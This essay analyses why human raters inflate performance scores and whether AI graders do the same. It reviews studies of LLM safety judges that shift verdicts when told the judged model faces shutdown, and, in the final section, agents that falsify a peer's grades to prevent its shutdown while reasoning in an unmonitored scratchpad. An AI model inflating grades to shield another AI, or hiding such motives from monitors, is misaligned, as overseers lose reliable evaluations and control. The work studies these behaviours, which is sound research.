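The most serious problem with the Miami comparison is that the two ratings used different forms. A principal who thinks a teacher is slightly below par can give her a 3 out of 6. On the four-point form, the principal has to choose between "effective" and "needs improvement", and may round up without meaning to inflate the rating. Grissom and Loeb acknowledge that the longer scale may have made principals more comfortable giving low scores. Rounding could explain many of the 39 teachers who got a private 3, but it poorly explains the 14 who got a 1 or a 2 and still averaged more than 3 on the official form. The labour market comparison has a similar problem, because "would you hire this worker again?" is a different question from how many stars the work deserves. An employer might sincerely give a decent programmer four stars and still prefer to try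 somebody else.

The delay between ratings matters less, because very few teachers go from very ineffective to effective in a few weeks, and employers gave both ratings on the same day.

Raters who volunteer may be more candid or more careful than those who don't. This is a small worry in Miami, where Grissom and Loeb completed 98 of 105 planned school visits and lost the rest to scheduling conflicts. On the labour market, about 81% of employers who left a public score also answered the private question. Those who answered it gave higher public scores than those who didn't, so the private answers may understate how many employers were unhappy.

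Even with identical forms and no volunteers, a field comparison mixes several consequences. An official rating in Miami could affect a teacher's job, and she would also see it and discuss it with her principal. A principal who dreads that conversation would inflate the rating even if no contract depended on it. Laboratory experiments can vary these consequences one at a time, but in a much weaker form.

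### Cutoffs and rankings

A fixed cutoff can work badly on inflated scores, as the labour market figures show. Based on the table above, if the platform had treated three stars or fewer as a failure, it would have caught only 37% of the contracts in which the employer privately didn't want the worker back. A cutoff of 4.75 stars would have caught 74% of them, but would also have failed about 10% of the contracts with satisfied employers.

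An organisation can recover some of the information lost to rating inflation by raising the cutoff, at least for a while. But once employers learn that 4.5 stars counts as a failure, they have a reason to give five, and when nearly everyone has the top score, no cutoff can separate good work from bad.

A uniform rise in scores doesn't affect decisions that depend only on rank, but these decisions can still be wrong because official and private ratings rank teachers differently. With a correlation of 0.55 and bell-shaped ratings, a district that selected the bottom 15% of teachers by official score would find only about 40% of the teachers in the bottom 15% by private score. It would find about 70% if the two forms differed only by noise. The flat official scores at the bottom of the Miami table suggest that even 40% may be too high for classroom teaching.

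Ranking teachers also does not correct for uneven inflation. If the gap for Black teachers is real, a Black teacher who would otherwise be at the median of the official ranking drops to about the 38th percentile, even though nobody rated her below "effective".

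## Why human raters inflate, and which reasons could apply to an AI

The Miami principals told researchers in confidence that some of their teachers were weak, but they rarely put it on the official form. For *Behind the Mask* (1987), Longenecker, Sims and Gioia interviewed executives from large organisations about why managers do this. The executives averaged more than 20 years of work experience and 13 years of managing people. According to Jantz's *An Analysis of the Political Considerations That Influence the Performance Appraisal Process* (2003), the three researchers counted a point as a finding only if at least 72% of the executives brought it up.

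The executives cared less about accuracy than about using ratings to reward and motivate their subordinates, and they generally felt entitled to change a rating when they had a good reason. Given the 72% rule, these views were probably common, at least among experienced managers in large firms. The rule doesn't show how often the executives inflated ratings or by how much, and they may have preferred to mention the more respectable reasons.

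Fletcher, in *The Politics of Appraisal*, lists eight reasons for inflating, drawn from these interviews and two later studies by Longenecker and his colleagues. Some concern the subordinate. The manager may want to get him a raise, keep a bad year off his permanent record, make allowance for personal problems or reward effort that didn't pay off. She may also fear that an honest rating would discourage him. Others concern the manager, who may want to avoid a row with a difficult employee or hide her department's problems from outsiders. *Employee Reactions to Perceived Political Motives in Performance Appraisal*, which also starts from *Behind the Mask*, divides such motives into "employee-serving" and "rater-serving".

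Managers sometimes deflate ratings too, though they report it less often. They do it to scare someone into working harder, to keep raises small or, as Jawahar and Williams note, to punish a rebellious subordinate who otherwise performs well. A manager who wants to get rid of someone can give him a low rating and hope he leaves, or a high one and hope another department promotes him.

### What school principals say

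Shaked, in *Why Principals Often Give Overly High Ratings on Teacher Evaluations*, interviewed 39 Israeli principals who had to rate teachers being considered for tenure or promotion. He didn't ask them directly whether they inflated ratings, but 21 said they did and another 10 implied it. Six more said only that it was common among Israeli principals, and two said they always gave teachers the ratings they deserved. These numbers can't show how common inflation is in Israel, because Shaked chose the principals for variety and raised the subject himself with those who hadn't mentioned it.

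The principals gave four main reasons, and some gave more than one:

| Reason for inflating | Principals who gave it |
|---|---|
| The full procedure takes too much time | 17 |
| Evaluation doesn't improve teaching | 14 |
| The form can't measure good teaching accurately | 12 |
| Low ratings would damage relationships | 11 |

One principal said the procedure took about nine meetings per teacher. She did only part of it and gave a high rating so the teacher wouldn't complain. Six principals said evaluation was useless because they couldn't dismiss a tenured teacher. One of them asked, "If evaluation is impotent, why should I give real scores?"

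The principals who gave the first two reasons inflated ratings because they thought an honest rating would achieve nothing and could still keep the teacher from being promoted. These reasons don't fit the usual account, in which managers inflate ratings because the ratings matter.

Kraft and Gilmour (2017) interviewed 24 principals, and Shaked summarises the findings. A rating below "proficient" could require up to four unannounced observations and then an improvement plan. Principals also dreaded the conversation with the teacher and the long process of replacing one. They also gave credit for potential, especially to beginners, which may help explain why novices in Miami got higher official ratings than their private ratings predicted.

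### Rating as a means to an end

Murphy and Cleveland (1995) argue that a rater usually has a goal, and that accuracy is only one possibility. Murphy and several co-authors restate the theory while arguing for the abolition of ratings in *Getting Rid of Performance Ratings* (Adler, Campion and colleagues, 2016), a published debate. A rater may want to influence the employee's future work, stay on good terms with him or improve her own standing, and high ratings usually serve all three goals. She may also want to live up to a personal standard, which can push ratings down, as with a professor who announces that he rarely gives an A. Murphy's side adds that few organisations reward accurate ratings or punish inflated ones.

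If this is right, much of the inflation happens after the rater has judged the employee. Padgett (1988), in *Performance Appraisal in Context*, tested this with 124 managers. Each gave an honest appraisal of one employee in an interview, which Padgett compared with the employee's latest official rating. The gap depended directly on how free the manager felt to be honest and how she expected the employee to react. But these are correlations with questionnaire answers, and a manager who has already inflated a rating may say afterwards that she wasn't free to be honest.

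Employees also seem to be more lenient towards people who can rate them back. Artz, Deller and Leonelli (2025) studied an online retailer where some pairs of employees rated each other at the same time, and found that these ratings were higher on average than one-sided ratings. These pairs may have been trading favours, but they were also more likely to be demographically similar and to work closely together, so they may just have liked each other more.

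Subordinates who rate their bosses also consider the consequences. Fletcher cites a survey by London and Wohlers (1991) in which 34% of subordinates said they would rate their manager differently if the rating were for appraisal instead of development. In Fletcher's own study of 170 staff at a British financial company, those who admitted to more political considerations tended to give their bosses higher ratings. The correlation was 0.19, so these considerations accounted for less than 4% of the variation in ratings.

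### A simple model of the choice

A small model shows how these motives could turn into numbers. A rater sees the true quality of the work, q, and gives it a rating, r. Inaccuracy costs her half the squared distance between the two, so a small lie costs almost nothing and a big one costs a lot. Each extra rating point also gains her an amount b, multiplied by the stakes, s:

payoff = s × b × r − ½ × (r − q)²

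Raising the rating slightly brings a gain of sb per point and an extra cost of r − q per point. She should keep raising it until the two are equal, so the best rating is

r = q + sb

Suppose b is 0.1 and the stakes are 2. The rater then adds 0.2 to everyone's rating, so a person who deserves 3.1 gets 3.3. Doubling the stakes doubles the inflation to 0.4, and with no stakes the rater gives everyone the rating they deserve. If the rater wants a person to do badly, b is negative and the rating is lower than the person deserves.

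Shaked's principals suggest adding to the model how much a rater cares about accuracy. The less a rater cares, the smaller the penalty for lying. If we multiply this penalty by a weight c, the best rating becomes q + sb/c, so halving c doubles the inflation even though the stakes are the same.

### What a cutoff does

Often a rater gains nothing from an extra tenth of a point, and all that matters is whether the person passes. Suppose she gains a lump B if the rating reaches a cutoff T, and nothing otherwise. Anyone at or above T gets an honest rating. Lifting someone from q to T costs ½(T − q)², so it is worth doing only if that is less than B, which means that

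q > T − √(2B)

With T = 3 and B = 0.125, the square root is 0.5, so the rater lifts everyone between 2.5 and 3 up to exactly 3. By lying for a person at 2.6, the rater loses 0.08 and gains 0.125. For a person at 2.4, the rater would lose 0.18, so he gives an honest 2.4 and the person fails. The ratings would pile up at 3, with a gap just below it.

Raising the stakes widens this band slowly. Doubling B widens it from 0.5 to about 0.71, and quadrupling B widens it to 1.

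### What the model predicts

The model predicts that inflation grows with the stakes, and the evidence partly supports this. Administrative ratings are higher than research ratings on average, but Jawahar and Williams found little further increase when one rating affected several decisions. Raters may care more about whether a rating has consequences than about how large those consequences are.

Where there is a pass mark, inflation should also be concentrated among people who deserve a rating just below it. The Miami ratings fit this poorly, because even teachers whom principals privately rated at the bottom averaged above 3 on the official form. Raising a deserved 1 to a 3 is worthwhile only if B is more than 2, which is 16 times its value in the example. Perhaps principals had that much to gain, since a low rating can bring months of extra work and conflict, or perhaps a big lie doesn't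 feel much worse to them than a small one.

Finally, the rater has to believe that the rating has consequences. If she thinks nothing depends on it, s is zero. If she doesn't know where the cutoff is, she can't aim for it. The two-purpose test can therefore miss inflation. A rater who is told nothing may guess that the rating counts, so telling her about the consequences changes little, even if she inflates every rating. A better baseline is to tell her that nothing depends on the rating.

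The model covers only leniency that responds to consequences, but a rater can be lenient without calculating what the rating will do. Marmet cites three workplace studies by Kane and colleagues (1995), who concluded that leniency is a stable characteristic of the rater, and a laboratory study by Sinclair (1988), in which people in a good mood gave more lenient ratings.

### Giving the benefit of the doubt

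A rater can also inflate ratings while trying to be accurate. *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression* (Golman and Bhatia, 2012) models a manager who isn't sure how good each employee is and feels worse about rating someone too low than too high.

In their example, employees average 50 with a standard deviation of 8, and the manager's impressions of them have errors with a standard deviation of 6. She considers underrating six times as bad as overrating. One employee looks like a 60. Some of that is probably luck, so her best estimate is 56.4. She then adds 5.1 points, which makes the odds six to one that she hasn't underrated him, and gives him 61.5. Another employee looks like a 40. Her best estimate for him is 43.6, and he gets 48.7. Weak employees gain the most because she moves their ratings towards the average before adding the same 5.1 points to everyone's.

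This makes the manager lenient whatever the rating is for. The purpose affects her ratings only if the consequences make underrating feel worse. Suppose she thinks underrating is twice as bad as overrating in a research rating, and six times as bad when pay is at stake. By the same formula, her ratings would be about 3 points higher when pay is at stake, a difference of nearly half their standard deviation.

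Golman and Bhatia's manager would stop inflating if she knew exactly how good everyone was. But in the interviews, many managers and principals described giving ratings they knew were too high, which suggests that uncertainty isn't the only cause of inflation. Clear-cut cases are therefore a useful test for any grader, human or AI, because uncertainty can't explain why obviously bad work would score higher when consequences are attached.

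### Which motives an AI grader could have

An AI grader has no salary and no colleagues to face, so few of the executives' reasons can apply to it unchanged. Some have plausible counterparts in AI graders, but evidence from human raters can't show whether those counterparts exist.

**Avoiding conflict.** A safety judge usually sends its verdict to a computer program and gets no reply from the system it judged, so it has no conflict to avoid. But developers train most chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may reward answers that are pleasant or that agree with them. Any resulting agreeableness could carry over into grading. The effect should be strongest when the author asks for the grade, as when a student submits her own essay.

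**Protecting the ratee.** This reason applies to an AI grader only if it has something like a preference about what happens to the person or system it grades. Developers train models to avoid causing harm, and a model might treat a dismissal or a shutdown as a harm. The same training could make it harsher when a pass would release a dangerous system to the public. So b could be positive or negative, depending on which consequence the instructions mention.

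**Looking like a good manager.** Managers may inflate their staff's ratings to make themselves look good, but nobody blames an AI reviewer for a weak paper that somebody else wrote. The motive is more plausible for an AI agent that checks its own team's work, particularly if its training rewarded the team's success. A model might also favour a copy of itself when grading it, but that would be favouritism, and it could occur even when the grade has no consequences.

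**Obtaining resources.** An AI grader may inflate ratings to avoid work, though it has no departmental budget to defend. If an agent has to repair every fault it reports, it can finish sooner by passing the work. Training that rewards finished tasks could teach it to pass faulty work. The agent would then be like the principal who skipped most of her nine meetings, and it could inflate ratings without any concern for the ratee.

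### Three candidate causes and how to tell them apart

These counterparts leave three main candidates for why an AI grader might change its scores when consequences are attached.

The simplest reason an AI might inflate ratings is **habit learned from human text**. Language models learn by predicting human writing, including references, reviews and appraisals. If people write more kindly when somebody's job is at stake, a model may do the same when its instructions mention a job, even if it has nothing to gain. It could equally learn strictness from writing about aircraft inspections. If this explanation is right, ratings should shift more for consequences people often write about, such as a firing, than for unfamiliar ones, such as retraining a model.

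**Training that rewards agreeableness** should make a grader lenient even when no consequences are mentioned. Mentioning consequences would change its grades mainly by hinting at what the person asking wants. For example, a warning that unsafe answers could hurt users suggests that the person wants strict grading, so an agreeable grader would become stricter.

A grader with **preferences about outcomes** would choose the verdict that leads to the result it favours. Of the three reasons, this is the closest to the human motives in the interviews, and the only one that requires the grader to connect its verdict to what happens next.

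Asking an AI grader why it inflates ratings is unlikely to reveal the real cause. Language models are trained on many human explanations for generous ratings, so a model can produce one whether or not it is accurate.

A better test reverses the consequences. The experimenter tells a safety judge in one condition that the other model will be shut down if the verdict is "unsafe", and in another that it will be shut down if the verdict is "safe". Compared with a judge told nothing about shutdown, a judge that favours keeping the model running should say "unsafe" less often in the first condition and more often in the second. If the word "shutdown" merely makes the judge more lenient, it should say "unsafe" less often in both.

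## Safety judges told what their verdict will do to the model

In the closest AI counterpart to the human purpose experiments, Gupta and colleagues told safety judges that their scores would lead to retraining, shutdown or wide release of the model under review. On average, the judges called slightly fewer responses "unsafe" than they did without that information. The shift is fairly consistent on one of the two safety benchmarks and close to zero on the other, and the study's design does not establish its cause.

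### How the experiment worked

Gupta and colleagues took requests from the benchmarks HarmBench (150 requests for harmful content), WildGuard (150 real-world attempts to get a bad answer out of a model), and MT-Bench (80 ordinary questions). For each benchmark they assembled four equal groups of responses, 1,520 in all, and froze them before judging began.

For one request about household chemicals, the safe response warned readers never to store bleach and ammonia together. The borderline response (the paper's term is "incorrect") named the gas they produce and mentioned what speeds up the reaction, but gave little warning. Another response was a refusal. The overtly harmful responses came from existing collections of bad AI answers.

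Three models judged every response: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each had to give a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", a score from 1 to 5 and a one-sentence reason. Only the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the task, changed:

| Prompt | What it said about the scores | Predicted effect on the judge |
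|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | None |
| Retraining | Models with consistently low scores must be retrained | More lenient |
| Shutdown | Models with consistently low scores will be removed for good | Much more lenient |
| Deployment | Models with consistently high scores will go to millions of users | Stricter |

Four prompts, three judges and 1,520 responses make 18,240 verdicts. A negative verdict shift means that the judge became more lenient than it was with the neutral prompt. The result that Gupta and colleagues stress most is for DeepSeek-R1 on borderline HarmBench responses. It called 33.1% of them "unsafe" with the neutral prompt and 23.3% with the deployment prompt, a shift of −9.8 points. In counts, about 49 "unsafe" verdicts fell to 35. (The paper's discussion attributes this fall to the shutdown prompt, but that prompt lowered the rate only to 30.8%.)

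### Leniency where strictness was expected

The deployment prompt was supposed to make judges stricter, because wrongly passing a model that will reach millions of people does more harm. Gupta and colleagues found that each of the three judges was more lenient on average, which they call the "deployment paradox". They suggest that training on human preferences has taught models to avoid conflict when an evaluation sounds important.

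This is less paradoxical if the judge favours the model it is judging. Wide release rewards that model much as a promotion rewards an employee, and managers tend to be generous when a promotion is at stake. A judge that favoured the model would be lenient under all three prompts.

But a judge that becomes lenient at any mention of consequences would produce the same result. In all three prompts, a "safe" verdict helps the model or spares it a bad outcome. Adding a prompt in which a "safe" verdict hurts the model could separate these two explanations.

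### Recounting the results

Gupta and colleagues base their claim of consistent leniency on 72 results, one for each combination of judge, prompt, type of response and safety benchmark. They count 58 with a shift of zero or below, and calculate that a coin toss would produce so many less than one time in 1,000. The shifts printed in their own appendix give 56:

| Benchmark | More lenient | No change | Stricter |
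|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 |
| Both | 46 | 10 | 16 |

Ten of the 56 are zeros, which are not evidence of leniency. Without them, 46 of 62 results are negative, and chance alone would still produce that many negatives only about once in 10,000 tries. On WildGuard alone, though, the split is 16 to 13, about what chance would produce.

Even the overall figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 72 results aren't independent. All three stakes prompts are compared with the same neutral run, so if a judge was by chance a little strict in that run, all three shifts would look lenient. Qwen, for instance, called 10.0% of the safe HarmBench responses "unsafe" with the neutral prompt (15 responses) and 7.3% with each of the others (11 responses), so a difference of four responses counts as three results.

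The average shifts also shrink when recalculated. The paper's summary gives averages that supposedly cover both benchmarks, but the detailed results yield smaller ones in every case:

| Judge | Retraining: reported, recalculated | Shutdown: reported, recalculated | Deployment: reported, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | −2.5, −1.3 | −3.0, −1.2 | −2.7, −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −3.1, −2.6 | −2.2, −1.7 | −2.8, −0.3 |
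| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.3, −2.6 | −2.6, −1.1 | −3.5, −2.4 |

The reported figures for Qwen match its HarmBench results alone, so that row may omit WildGuard by mistake. The recalculated average is −1.6 points (−2.7 on HarmBench and −0.5 on WildGuard), compared with a reported average of about −2.9.

The recalculated averages also weaken the deployment paradox. On WildGuard, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 became slightly stricter under the deployment prompt, as originally predicted, and only DeepSeek-V3 became more lenient. Across judges and benchmarks, the average shift toward leniency was largest for retraining (−2.2), followed by shutdown (−1.3) and deployment (−1.2). A judge protecting the other model should have reacted most to shutdown, the harshest consequence, although differences this small could be noise.

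### What happened on ordinary questions

The 72 results leave out MT-Bench, where the shifts were larger and went in both directions. DeepSeek-V3 called 73.8% of the flawed answers "unsafe" with the neutral prompt and 61.3% with the deployment prompt. That 12.5-point drop is bigger than the 9.8-point drop the paper presents as its largest. But the same judge became harsher on refusals, calling 55.0% of them "unsafe" with the neutral prompt and 66.3% with the shutdown prompt.

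DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen both called most polite refusals to answer ordinary questions "unsafe", even with the neutral prompt, although such refusals harm nobody. This is probably because Gupta and colleagues gave the judges no safety policy, so the judges may have used "unsafe" to mean "bad answer". If so, the MT-Bench results are more about quality than safety. They also don't fit a general tendency towards leniency, because the stakes prompts made these judges more lenient on flawed answers but stricter on unhelpful ones.

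DeepSeek-R1's MT-Bench results are too sparse to use, because each figure is based on only 9 to 13 responses. Many of its verdicts seem to be missing. It should have produced 4,560 across the three stakes prompts, but the reported sample sizes add up to 3,460.

### Which of the changed verdicts were mistakes

A judge that labels fewer responses "unsafe" may be getting more accurate. By design, the correct verdict for responses in the safe and refusal groups is "safe", so each "unsafe" label removed from them corrects an error. Of the 46 lenient results, 21 concern these two groups.

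| Type of response | "Unsafe" with the neutral prompt | Average shift, HarmBench | Average shift, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 7.1% | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| Refusal | 0.9% | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Borderline | 38.3% | −5.9 | −1.3 |
| Overtly harmful | 81.5% | −2.2 | −0.8 |

Verdicts on the borderline responses changed most, but it isn't clear which verdict those responses deserve. For the safety benchmarks, a model wrote them after being told to make them subtly harmful, and the paper reports no human check of whether it succeeded. Reasonable people could disagree about the bleach example, which a chemistry teacher might say. Only the overtly harmful group shows clear false acceptances, and its "unsafe" rate fell by about 1.5 points on average, from 81.5% to 80.0%. That drop is small compared with the 18.5% of these responses that the judges already passed with the neutral prompt.

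Gupta and colleagues conclude that judges are most open to influence when a response is ambiguous, but a small, general shift towards leniency fits the data about as well. Suppose a judge says "unsafe" whenever a response seems worse than some threshold, and the stakes raise that threshold slightly for all responses. More verdicts will change where many responses lie near the threshold, as in the borderline group, than where nearly all lie on one side. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve, raising the threshold by 0.08 standard deviations would lower the "unsafe" rate by about 3.0 points for borderline responses, 2.2 for overtly harmful ones and 1.0 for safe ones. The actual average drops were 3.6, 1.5 and 0.9 points.

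### Comparing the shift with the human effect

The same bell curve allows a rough comparison of these judges with human raters. Gupta and colleagues collected scores from 1 to 5 but report only the verdicts, which aren't enough to calculate the effect size d directly. However, each percentage can be converted into a threshold on the curve. A threshold with 33.1% of responses above it is 0.44 standard deviations above the average response, and one with 23.3% above it is 0.73 above. The largest shift on the safety benchmarks is therefore about 0.29 standard deviations.

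The "unsafe" rate for the average borderline response fell from 38.3% to 34.7%, which moves the threshold from 0.30 to 0.39, a shift of about 0.1. The shift is 0.16 on HarmBench alone and 0.03 on WildGuard.

The human average is 0.25, or 0.39 when the raters belong to the organisation. The fair figure to compare with these is 0.1 rather than 0.29, because the human figures are averages and 0.29 is the most extreme of 72 results. At 0.1, the effect is less than half the human average and close to what Jawahar and Williams found in laboratory studies. That seems about right for an experiment in which the consequences were only described in a sentence of a prompt.

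The comparison is still loose, because the human studies divide the effect by the spread of ratings among all the people rated, while the 0.1 figure comes from dividing by the spread among borderline responses only. Those responses were meant to resemble each other, so their ratings probably vary less than those of a mixed pool. Using the spread of a mixed pool would make the AI effect look even smaller.

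### Would any added text have done the same?

The neutral prompt is one sentence, "You are a helpful AI assistant." The stakes prompts add 25 to 30 words under the heading "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", and some of these words are not about consequences. The shutdown prompt also calls the evaluation a critical safety audit, and the retraining prompt mentions a safety monitoring programme. Because the neutral prompt has no filler text, there is no way to tell whether a judge is reacting to the stated consequences or to the length, the capital letters or the word "audit".

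In the rewording test by Weng and colleagues, only moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond the background rate. The same move changed 6.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. In one case, an agent had refused a plainly illegal request, and the judge's verdict switched because of where an irrelevant exception appeared in the policy.

These percentages can't be compared directly with a verdict shift, because they count every changed verdict, while a verdict shift measures the net change in one direction. If ten verdicts in a hundred change to "safe" and another ten change to "unsafe", 20% have changed but the verdict shift is zero. A change in wording could imitate the effect of stakes only if most of the verdicts it changed moved in the same direction.

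Some changes in wording do shift judges' verdicts. When Weng and colleagues described safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour, three of their four main judges leaned towards "safe", though this version also changed the default verdict for doubtful cases. When the researchers added pointless official details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". If official-sounding filler makes judges stricter, it can't explain why Gupta and colleagues' stakes prompts made them more lenient, and the true effect of the stakes could be larger than measured. But the comparison is limited because the filler went into the policy, not the system prompt, and the judges were different models.

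*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) includes a proper filler control. Three models checked 465 maths solutions that humans had already verified, so every reported error was a false alarm. Some runs began with an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution, and others began with filler, an unrelated exchange of the same length. The filler changed the false-alarm rate by 1.6 points for one model and hardly at all for the other two. Compared with the filler, the repair exchange lowered the rate by 2.8 to 11.5 points, for every model and all five wordings of the task.

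Extra length alone had little effect in that experiment, which makes the missing filler in the stakes study a little less worrying. But a checker became considerably more lenient without being told that anything was at stake, so leniency after a change of context doesn't by itself show that a model cares about consequences. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also told the models outright to be lenient, which lowered false alarms by 13.9, 4.1 and 1.8 points. Next to those drops, an average shift of 1.6 points from a hint about consequences isn't negligible, though the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

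### How much judges change with no new information

Judges also vary when the prompt stays the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. Rephrasing the instructions reversed the majority in a quarter of the cases tested. The test was hard because the two answers in each pair were about equally good and the models ran with a setting that makes their output more random. A majority vote needed 11 repeats on average to be 95% likely to match the majority verdict from all 50.

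Gupta and colleagues seem to have run each prompt only once. Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 ran on the least random setting, but DeepSeek-R1, which produced the −9.8-point shift, did not. If a judge changed 7% of its verdicts between identical runs, roughly the rate Weng and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4-mini on the least random setting, its "unsafe" rate over 150 responses would typically move by about 2 points from one run to the next. Most of the 72 shifts are no larger than 3 points, so individually they are weak evidence. Noise this size wouldn't produce a −9.8-point shift alone, but the most extreme of many noisy results usually overstates the true effect.

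A few individual results are stronger. Qwen's shift of −6.0 on borderline HarmBench responses under the retraining prompt is a net change of only nine verdicts, but Gupta and colleagues report that it is significant at the 1% level. For that to be true, nearly all the changes must have gone from "unsafe" to "safe", which random flipping would be unlikely to produce. Noise also averages out over thousands of verdicts, so it is a poor explanation for the −2.7 on HarmBench as a whole.

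Wording effects don't average out in the same way, because the experiment tested only one phrasing of each consequence, however many responses the judges saw. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) used a better design for measuring wording effects. They gave 25 judges each item under two wordings, repeated each wording, and subtracted the disagreement between repeats from the disagreement between wordings. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The loss was largest when judges rated a summary from 1 to 5, about three times the next largest. An AI grader that gives marks may therefore be more sensitive to phrasing than one that picks between two options.

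Some evidence suggests that safety judges' verdicts are hard to change. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 judges irrelevant background information and found no notable loss of accuracy. When they changed the definition of "unsafe", the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, although the new definitions required changing more than 15%. Weng and colleagues, by contrast, changed 32% to 71% of verdicts by replacing a strict policy with a lenient one. The difference may be that the lenient policy only raised the threshold for calling something a violation, while Alloula and colleagues' definitions contradicted what the judges had learned in training, for example by declaring every mention of self-harm safe. A hint about stakes doesn't contradict that training, so judges can respond by raising the threshold slightly, and the HarmBench results seem consistent with this.

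### Did the reasoning really never mention the stakes?

Gupta and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning never mentioned the consequences in 4,560 verdicts. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal this bias. If true, this would matter a great deal, because reading the reasoning is the most obvious way to catch a judge that is protecting another model.

The evidence comes from an automatic keyword search. Some of the keywords are telling, such as "millions of users" and "my verdict will", but others, such as "consequence", "production", "permanently" and "shut down", are ordinary words in any discussion of harmful requests. A judge that reads a response about making drugs could easily mention drug production or legal consequences without referring to what will happen to the model it is judging.

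The search should therefore have produced some false hits. If only one piece of reasoning in 500 contained a listed word by accident, the 3,460 verdicts in the printed tables would produce about seven hits, and the chance of none would be about one in 1,000. A count of zero makes it more likely that something went wrong with the search. For example, it may have run on text that left out the reasoning. The paper reports no test of the search on reasoning known to contain the words, which would have shown whether it worked.

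However, judges' explanations often leave out something that influenced the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose between two answers, one labelled as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025. Swapping the labels moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points on factual questions, but GPT-4o was one of four models whose explanations never mentioned the dates on those questions. Gemma 3's explanations mentioned them 46% of the time and Qwen3's 57% of the time, and both models still favoured the newer label. When these two models judged creative writing, the rates fell to 0% and 5%.

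A judge can easily hide an influence or fail to notice it, but how often this happens depends on the model and the task. Marioriyad and colleagues also looked only at brief justifications, which leave a model little room to mention anything, whereas DeepSeek-R1 reasons at greater length. DeepSeek-R1 may well have mentioned the stakes only rarely, but this search is not strong enough evidence that it never did.

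### Newer models and other kinds of grading

No published study appears to have repeated the stakes experiment on a frontier model. The three judges Gupta and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and none is a specialised safety judge. Better models may be less sensitive to phrasing. Weng and colleagues found that rewrites that kept the meaning changed no more of GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts than running the same prompt twice did. But the model changed 59% of its verdicts when the policy became more lenient, so it responds to changes in meaning. A sentence about shutdown also changes what a prompt means, and its effect on such a model is unknown.

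The closest thing to another test of stated consequences concerns the checker's own workload. In a side experiment, Mazaheri and Mazaheri told models either that they would have to repair a solution themselves only if they reported an error, or that they would have to repair it regardless. A checker avoiding work would report fewer errors in the first version. Qwen3.6-27B reported more, and its false alarms rose by about 3 points under all five wordings. This is evidence against work avoidance, but only for one model, and results for these stated duties differed between model families.

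Studies of AI graders for exams or job applications don't seem to have varied the stakes either. The closest one, *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026), varied the instructions given to 17 open models grading two computer-science exams. A short preamble telling them to be strict raised the average error of 14 models to at least 8 points, and three of those stopped grading altogether. The cause was two sentences about withholding credit, one of which was "never give partial credit", rather than the stern tone. A test of stakes in exam grading would have to leave such instructions out of the prompt, because otherwise it would measure whether models follow them.

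Outside grading, higher stakes can make models more careful. *ContextAdapt* (2026) tested 12 models in professional scenarios and found that they behaved appropriately 93.7% of the time when stakes were high and 83.4% when they were low. But in one set of scenarios, 10 of the 12 models did worse when stakes were high, and Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% to 30.0%.

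## AI agents that grade a colleague who may be shut down or fired

Safety judges changed their verdicts only slightly when told in one sentence that a model might be shut down, but they had no history with the model they were judging. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) describes AI graders in a position more like a manager's. An AI agent at an invented company reviews the work of another agent it has worked with before, and the company will shut that agent down if it gets a low score. All eight models in the study protected their colleagues in some way without being asked.

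### The grading scenarios

In one scenario, the agent summarises a year of financial results and grades them from A to C. The figures show steady losses, so the company's guidelines require a C, and a C triggers the shutdown. In another, the agent marks 20 of its colleague's answers against a benchmark, and the company retires any agent that scores below a threshold. The answers are bad enough to fail if marked accurately. This scenario has three versions: factual questions, word associations, and a mock safety test in which text about the colour red stands in for harmful content.

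A third scenario repeats the marking task, but some agents learn that humans are watching and will retrain or replace them if they disobey, while others learn that nobody is watching. It is meant to show whether graders are accurate when watched and generous when alone, the opposite of the Miami principals, who were candid in private and generous on the official form. The study also covers ways of preventing a shutdown that don't involve grading.

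The agent learns about its past relationship with the colleague from a company file, its instructions or a stored memory. The record includes a trust score out of 10, which is 9.5 for a good relationship, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for a bad one.

The work being graded deserves to fail, so every pass is a false acceptance. This avoids the main difficulty in the field studies, where nobody knew what score a teacher or freelancer deserved. An agent can still pass bad work by mistake, so the published rates of score inflation are increases over a baseline, not the raw share of runs that ended in a pass.

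Potter and colleagues found that models protected even colleagues they recognised as uncooperative, and protected cooperative ones more. The highest rate for any behaviour in the study was 99%, which shouldn't be read as a rate of score inflation.

### What the agents wrote while grading

Some agents wrote that they were grading to prevent a shutdown. The researchers had given them a scratch pad and told them that nobody would monitor it. Kahn's (2026) news report on the study, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes how Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scores against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct, and reasoned that this would lift its colleague above the shutdown threshold.

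Written reasoning in which the agent connects the score to what happens next is better evidence of a preference about outcomes than a small change in a judge's average verdict. The agent also resembles a manager who gives a weak employee a score just high enough to pass. But written reasoning can be unreliable, and a model acting out a story would write the same thing.

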